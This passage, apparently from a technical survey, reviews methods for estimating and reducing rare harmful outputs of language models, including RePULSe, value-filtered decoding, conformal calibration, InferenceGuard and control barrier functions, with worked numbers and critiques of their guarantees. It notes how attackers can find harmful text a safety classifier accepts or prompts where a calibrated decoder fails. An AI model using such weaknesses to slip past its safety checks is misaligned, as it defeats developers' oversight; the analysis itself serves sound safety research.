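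*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains a copy of the model to produce the rare event and uses that copy as the proposal. They tested the method on events as rare as one in a billion whose probabilities they could check independently. For a simple type of event with probability below one in ten million, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the training. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of the estimates for such events were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

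A proposal that rarely produces one kind of harm can give a falsely low estimate. Most runs will miss that kind, and an occasional run will find it and give it a very large weight. Yang and colleagues report such a failure for the method in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026), which repeatedly modifies texts to sample from a tilted distribution. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the method found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

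Liu and colleagues sample only from the original model, so they need no separate proposal. Their method copies promising prefixes, as sequential Monte Carlo does, but it first sorts the prefixes into groups and preserves each group's total weight when it copies or drops members. The estimate is unbiased for any choice of groups, but a poor choice makes it noisy. None of these methods can count harm that the judge does not detect.

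### Using the harmful samples in training

Sampling toward harm can also help to reduce it. Ordinary reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad response only when the model happens to produce it, so progress slows as bad responses become rare. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, address this with RePULSe. It trains a second model to approximate

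current model's probability · exp(−reward/beta), renormalized

which is the usual tilt with the sign of the reward reversed. RePULSe draws low-reward responses from this second model, reweights them to match the target more closely, and lowers their probability under the main model. At the same time, it trains the main model on its own responses to keep the average reward high. This changes the weights, so it prepares a safer reference model rather than steering one at inference.

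In a toy experiment, DistilGPT2 completed "This man is a" with two tokens, and Zhao and colleagues calculated the exact probability of the words on a list of mostly swear words. Standard methods lowered this probability quickly at first but then made little progress. RePULSe continued to lower it and reached a much lower value, with nearly the same average reward.

They also trained models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial prompts. RePULSe achieved a better tradeoff between average return, which includes the KL penalty, and the frequency of very low rewards. It did so with half as many updates to the main model, which compensated for its extra sampling. It also seemed to make the models harder to attack with optimized prompt suffixes, but that test used only ten prompts.

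RePULSe's advantage depended on training the main model almost to convergence. With weaker KL penalties, where convergence takes longer, standard methods given twice as many passes through the data did much better than RePULSe. Responses were at most 100 tokens long, and the tests of the larger model used 10,000 responses for each trained copy, too few to detect a one-in-a-million failure. Zhao and colleagues also defined bad responses as those given a low score by the reward model used in training, so neither the training nor the test would have caught harmful responses that this model scores highly. The second model is deliberately trained to produce harmful text, and a capable version could do damage if someone stole or released it.

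## Safety thresholds and calibrated guarantees

A penalty on harmful responses divides their odds by some factor, so the remaining rate depends on how often the reference model produces them. A developer who wants a stated safety level can instead forbid some continuations.

### The smallest change that obeys a rule

Suppose a rule forbids some of the possible next tokens. Of all the next-token distributions that obey it, the one closest to the reference model in KL divergence keeps the reference probabilities of the allowed tokens and divides them by their sum, Z. For any distribution q that obeys the rule,

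KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q ‖ filtered) + ln(1/Z)

The last term is the same for every such q, and the first is zero only when q is the filtered distribution, so the filtered distribution is the KL projection onto the constraint. Removing tokens with a total probability of 5% gives a divergence of about 0.05 nats and multiplies each remaining token's probability by 1.05. The rule needs no beta or reward scale, but the developer has to decide which tokens to forbid.

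### Value-filtered decoding

*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) describes a decoder that blocks tokens likely to lead to an unsafe response. Let V(prefix) be the probability that the reference model will complete the prefix safely, the kind of value FUDGE estimates. The decoder blocks every token for which V(prefix + token) is below a threshold c.

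The paper proves that with exact values this filter never makes the model less safe. V is a martingale under the reference model, so the value of a prefix equals the average value one token later. If that average is at least c, the blocked tokens are all below average, and removing them can't lower the average of the rest. Repeating the argument backward from the last token shows that the filtered model is at least as likely as the reference model to finish safely. Its probability of finishing safely is therefore at least c at every prefix it reaches. The paper calls this result a safety floor.

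With exact values, the floor is higher. After the last token, V is either 0 or 1, so any positive threshold blocks every token that would complete an unsafe response. The filtered model is then always safe, provided at least one token is allowed at every step. This condition can fail only at the first token, because a prefix with a value of at least c always has a next token with a value of at least c.

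The threshold therefore determines how early the filter acts, and this affects which safe responses appear. It doesn't set the safety level when the values are exact. Suppose again that a rule forbids "Try again later" in the lamp example. After "Try", the reference model finishes with a permitted reply only 1.1% of the time.

| Steering | "Call the shop" | "Try the fuse" | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
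| Reference model conditioned on a permitted reply | 90% | 10% | 2.30 nats |
| Value filter, c = 0.05 | 100% | 0% | 2.41 nats |
| Value filter, c = 0.01 | 9% | 91% | 4.10 nats |

None of these models gives the forbidden reply. The higher threshold blocks "Try", which also rules out a permitted reply. The lower threshold gives the same result as hard masking. The filter makes the smallest change at each token, but not the smallest change to the whole response.

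### How often the filter disturbs safe responses

The main purpose of the method is to avoid needless intervention, which means changing a response that would have been safe anyway. If P is the share of the reference model's responses that are safe, then

share of safe responses whose value ever falls below c ≤ [c/(1 − c)] · [(1 − P)/P]

Einbinder and colleagues write the second factor as an average over prompts, which simplifies to this ratio. Their proof compares how likely the text so far is among unsafe responses and among safe ones. For a prompt with safety probability p, the ratio of these two likelihoods is

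[(1 − V)/V] · [p/(1 − p)]

The ratio starts at 1, and its average over safe responses stays at 1. By Ville's inequality, a nonnegative martingale that starts at 1 reaches a level L with probability at most 1/L. V falls below c exactly when the ratio exceeds [(1 − c)/c] · [p/(1 − p)], so for a given prompt, the probability that V ever falls below c during a safe response is at most the inverse of this level.

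Counting responses gives the same result. Suppose 860 of 1,000 responses are safe and c is 0.2. At least 80% of the responses whose value falls below 0.2 should end up unsafe. Only 140 responses are unsafe, so at most 175 can fall below 0.2, and at most 35 of those are safe. The filter thus disturbs at most about 4% of the safe responses. At c = 0.5, the limit is about 16%.

A learned value generally isn't a martingale, so this bound no longer applies. Einbinder and colleagues replace it with conformal calibration, which sets the threshold c from data. They generate responses to held-out prompts with the unsteered model, keep the safe ones, and record the lowest estimated value along each. The filter would intervene on a response if its lowest value were below c. With 860 safe responses and a permitted intervention rate, alpha, of 5%, they choose the highest c that leaves at most 42 of these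 minimums below it.

The probability of disturbing a new safe response is then at most 5%, averaged over calibration sets and new responses. This requires the new safe responses to come from the same distribution as the calibration ones.

The guarantee limits needless intervention for any value estimate, even a useless one. If the estimates were random numbers unrelated to safety, the calibrated filter would disturb about 5% of safe responses, but it would also disturb only about 5% of unsafe ones, so calibration doesn't limit unsafe output.

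### A wrong value at a single token

Einbinder and colleagues also compare the filter with Controlled Decoding's rule, which weights each token by exp(V/beta). If no candidate's value is off by more than η, the total variation distance between the next-token distributions with exact and estimated values is at most

tanh( η / (2 · beta) )

For η = 0.1, this is 0.05 at beta = 1 and 0.46 at beta = 0.1.

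For the filter, the error depends on how many tokens have values near the threshold c. If no candidate's value is within 0.1 of c, value errors of up to 0.1 have no effect. But if c is 0.5 and two equally likely tokens have values of 0.55 and 0.45, value errors of 0.06 can make the decoder always pick the second token instead of the first, which gives the largest possible distance, 1. The filter is therefore more robust than the other rule except when values are close to the threshold, where it is more fragile. Both results concern a single token, and errors can accumulate over a response under either rule.

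A further result compares the filter and the exponential rule by the average true value of the next token when every estimate is wrong by η in the direction of the threshold. The filter does better if its probability of picking a token truly below c and the exponential rule's probability of picking one truly above c add up to less than 1.

This comparison sets the exponential rule's strength so that the estimated values average c, while the filter requires every token to reach c. In one simulation, c is 0.65 and 50 equally likely tokens have values spread evenly from 0 to 1. With exact values, the stricter requirement alone gives the filter a lead of about 0.18. The lead shrinks to 0.17 at η = 0.05 and 0.11 at η = 0.2, so the errors hurt the filter more in this case.

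### Results with learned values

Einbinder and colleagues used Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 E4B as reference models, with prompts from the safety datasets HH-RLHF, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF. They trained a small network to estimate V from the model's hidden states, using 5,000 prompts with 16 or 24 responses each. The baselines were unsteered decoding, Controlled Decoding, ARGS and CARDS, which accepts or rejects candidates according to their estimated value. All the steering methods used the same value network.

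The filter's responses were the most similar to the unsteered model's. Its tradeoff between safety and helpfulness was about as good as the baselines' or better on HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, but it had no advantage in helpfulness on PKU-SafeRLHF. The share of safe responses it disturbed was close to alpha, as intended. The table shows results on HH-RLHF, where 84% of the unsteered model's responses were harmless.

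| Alpha | Responses left unchanged | Harmless | Helpful | Responses using the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83% | 83% | 50% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 64% | 90% | 48% | 1.5% |
| 45% | 44% | 94% | 45% | 4.5% |
| 65% | 31% | 96% | 43% | 9.5% |
| 85% | 13% | 96% | 42% | 68% |

At an alpha of 5%, the filter changed about one response in six without making the model measurably safer. Larger safety gains came only when the developer accepted many needless interventions.

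The fallback in the last column applies when the decoder finds no allowed token. The decoder samples up to 40 candidates, and if all of their estimated values are below c, it uses the candidate with the highest estimate. This lets generation continue but violates the threshold. Stopping or refusing at that point would avoid the violation.

Another reason the safety floor doesn't apply to the deployed method is that it requires the true V, whereas the network's estimated probabilities were miscalibrated by 13 to 20 percentage points on average. A threshold of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean an 80% chance of a safe ending. Filtering can also make individual responses worse. When asked how to make a crack pipe, the unsteered model discouraged drug use, while the filtered model went on to describe how people typically make one.

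Einbinder and colleagues used the same Llama 3.1 8B model to label the training and calibration data and to judge the final responses, so the evaluation can't reveal harm that Llama consistently misses. After revising Llama's instructions to improve agreement, they agreed with it on 256 of 280 examples (91.4%). The 8.6% disagreement is larger than the 4% of responses that Llama still judged harmful at the best settings.

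A separate test added random noise to the value estimates at every token. At the highest level, the noise had twice the standard deviation of the estimates along a response.

| Dataset and alpha | Harmless, unsteered | Harmless, filter (no noise, most noise) | Harmless, Controlled Decoding (no noise, most noise) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, 45% | 84% | 93.5%, 94.5% | 90.5%, 89.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, 85% | 76% | 93.5%, 87.5% | 79.5%, 79.5% |
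| BeaverTails, 65% | 86% | 92.5%, 89.5% | 88.5%, 87.0% |

The filter was safer than Controlled Decoding in 14 of 15 comparisons, including those at intermediate noise levels. But the large gap on PKU-SafeRLHF, 93.5% against 79.5%, compares a very strong filter with a very weak tilt. The filter used an alpha of 85%, which Einbinder and colleagues advise against because it does little to preserve the reference model's behavior. Controlled Decoding used a beta of 5, so it could change the odds between two tokens by at most a factor of 1.22. On PKU-SafeRLHF, noise also lowered the filter's score by 6 points and left Controlled Decoding's unchanged. The test therefore doesn't show that the filter is less sensitive to noise at equal steering strength.

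### Calibrating on unsafe output

A developer who wants to limit unsafe output has to measure it. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) runs the complete decoder on calibration prompts, scores the responses with a guardrail model, and calculates an upper bound on the average risk. If the average risk score is 1% over 1,000 responses, the bound is about 2% at 95% confidence. If every response scored zero, the bound would still be about 0.3%. Certifying a rate of one in a million this way would take roughly three million responses that all score zero.

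Kang and colleagues' decoder checks each sentence or similar unit of text as it finishes, and resamples any unit that the guardrail flags. They state that if a flagged passage always makes the whole response unacceptable, the output follows the reference distribution conditioned on passing the guardrail. This is incorrect in general. Suppose a response begins with A or B, each half the time, and both pass. After A, only 10% of continuations pass, while after B all of them do. Conditioning on a pass gives A a probability of about 9%, but the decoder resamples only the continuation, so A still begins half of the responses. The error doesn't affect the risk bound, because the bound comes from measuring the decoder's own responses.

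### Conformal policy control

The previous section's density-ratio bound assumes that all the added probability might go to harmful responses. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use data to find out whether it does. They start with a safe policy whose average loss is within the developer's tolerance, and an optimized policy that may not be safe. The deployed policy is

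deployed(response) ∝ min( optimized(response), M · safe(response) )

A small M keeps it close to the safe policy, and a large M lets it follow the optimized one.

To choose M, they take logged responses from the safe policy and reweight each by its probability under the deployed policy divided by its probability under the safe one. This estimates the deployed policy's loss without running it. They raise M until the estimate, plus an allowance for the worst possible next response, would exceed the tolerance. If the safe policy gives false answers 1% of the time and the tolerance is 2%, the worst-case bound allows a density ratio of only 2. The data may support a much higher ratio if the optimized policy doesn't favor false answers.

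Prinster and colleagues prove that for losses between 0 and B,

average loss ≤ tolerance + max(tolerance, B − tolerance) · ε

where ε measures how much the chosen M changes, in relative terms, when one calibration example is replaced by another. With a tolerance of 2%, B = 1 and ε = 0.01, the limit is about 3%. The proof assumes exact weights, which are too expensive to compute, so the implementation estimates them. It takes the largest weight in a sample as the largest possible one, which may miss rare responses with larger weights.

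In a test that resembles protein design, a small language model proposed sequences that had to satisfy constraints. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals eventually violated them, while the calibrated policies controlled the violation rate. The paper's medical question-answering test used a related method that removes doubtful claims from finished answers, so it isn't evidence about steering a chatbot.

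### A safety budget for each response

A limit on the average safety cost across responses allows some to be very unsafe if others compensate. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) gives every response its own budget. A cost model assigns each token a safety cost of zero or more, and the decoder's state includes the remaining budget as well as the text. A response that exhausts its budget incurs an infinite penalty.

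The main theorem follows almost directly from this penalty. If a policy has any positive probability of exhausting the budget, its expected penalty is infinite, so an optimal policy with a finite expected penalty must stay within the budget with probability one. The theorem requires that such a policy exists and that the decoder finds it.

The practical method, InferenceGuard, uses a large finite penalty and searches over a limited number of candidate passages with a learned critic. On prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF with a budget of 10, it kept 91.04% of responses within budget for Alpaca-7B and 100% for Beaver-7B-v3, a safety-tuned model. The almost-sure result doesn't carry over to the search, since about 9% of Alpaca-7B's responses exceeded the budget. Even if Beaver-7B-v3's 100% covers all 3,400 test prompts, its true violation rate could be nearly one in a thousand. Ji and colleagues leave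 jailbreaks to future work.

### Control barrier functions

Engineers use control barrier functions to keep vehicles and robots out of dangerous states. The function h is at least zero in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, and the controller limits how quickly h can fall. Miyaoka and Inoue (2024), in *CBF-LLM*, applied the idea to text. Their decoder allows a token only if

h(prefix + token) ≥ γ · h(prefix)

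for a fixed γ between 0 and 1. If h starts at zero or above, it can never become negative. With γ = 0.9 and h = 0.5, the next token can lower h to 0.45 at most, and ten tokens can lower it to 0.17. Miyaoka and Inoue (2025), in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive the resulting decoder as a KL projection, so it again removes forbidden tokens and renormalizes.

This barrier scores the text so far, whereas the value filter predicts how the text will end. Miyaoka and Inoue built h from a sentiment classifier: the score for "positive" minus the higher of the scores for "neutral" and "negative". "Safe" here means the classifier labels the text positive. They note that the classifier was trained on whole texts and may misjudge fragments. The rule may also reject "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!" before its second half is generated. A version that looks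 several tokens ahead reduces this problem.

The guarantee holds for each prompt separately, provided that the starting text is acceptable and every step has an allowed token. The survey *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) describes a related approach that steers the model by changing a one-token prefix to the prompt. Under mild technical assumptions, a toxicity classifier then defines a control barrier function for almost every choice of the model's weights.

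Other versions act on hidden states. *BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) learns barriers from the hidden states of safe and unsafe responses and calculates the smallest correction that satisfies a barrier condition. The method greatly reduced the success of ten kinds of jailbreak attack on four model families. The paper states that the guarantee depends on the learned barriers capturing the intended safety property. The training data makes this difficult because it labels every token of an unsafe response "unsafe", including harmless opening words.

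An ordinary barrier also lets the text come arbitrarily close to the boundary, where a small modeling error can push it across. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh et al., 2026) requires a minimum distance from the boundary and calculates how large a disturbance the guarantee can tolerate. The proof models the transformer as a continuous-time system and assumes a suitable starting state, a classifier that responds to changes in the state, and enough control over the state.

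### Risk-averse objectives

A developer can also keep the KL penalty and change the cost term in the objective. *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (Liang and Yu, 2026) minimizes a mixture of the average cost and the conditional value at risk (CVaR), plus beta times the KL divergence. CVaR at the 95% level is the average cost of the worst 5% of outputs.

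For a fixed cost threshold, the problem reduces to ordinary tilting with a modified cost that gives more weight to the part of the cost above the threshold. With equal weight on the average and on CVaR at the 95% level, each unit of cost above the threshold counts 21 times as much as a unit below it. The soft values and samplers from earlier sections then apply unchanged, and a one-dimensional search finds the threshold.

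Liang and Yu bound the total variation distance between the sampler's output and its target, assuming bounded costs, exact resampling at each step and other conditions. This bound guarantees accurate sampling but does not limit the cost of bad outputs. CVaR also gives little extra weight to very rare disasters. At the 95% level, an event with a probability of one in a million counts at most 20 times as much as in the plain average. Liang and Yu tested the sampler on synthetic data and image generation, but not on text. The worst outputs improved, and average cost remained competitive.

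### Labels, averages and shifted prompts

| Method | What the guarantee limits | What counts as unsafe | Average or every prompt | New kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value filter with exact values | Unsafe responses | The label that V predicts | Every prompt with an allowed first token | Covered only if V stays exact |
| Calibrated value filter | Needless interventions | Llama's label | Average | Not covered |
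| C-SafeGen | Average risk of the output | The guardrail's score | Average | Not covered |
| Conformal policy control | Average loss | The recorded loss | Average | Not covered |
| InferenceGuard's ideal policy | Responses over budget | The cost model's score | Every prompt that can be answered within budget | Covered for the score |
| CBF-LLM | Text with a negative h | The classifier's label | Every prompt that starts with acceptable text | Covered for the label |
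| Risk-averse steering | Distance from the target distribution | The chosen cost function | The output distribution being steered | Requires new value estimates and a new threshold |

These guarantees apply to actual harm only if the labels or costs measure it correctly. Calibration has an advantage here because people can label the finite sample of responses it uses. A rule that checks every candidate token needs an automatic classifier, and an attacker can look for harmful text that the classifier accepts.

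As with Chittepu and colleagues' limit on average cost, a calibrated average allows a decoder to fail every time on a few prompts, and an attacker can search for those prompts. Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is less informative about individual prompts and depends on a stable mix of prompts. If the share of prompts on which the decoder fails rises from 1% to 10% after deployment, so does the rate of harm, even though the decoder hasn't changed.
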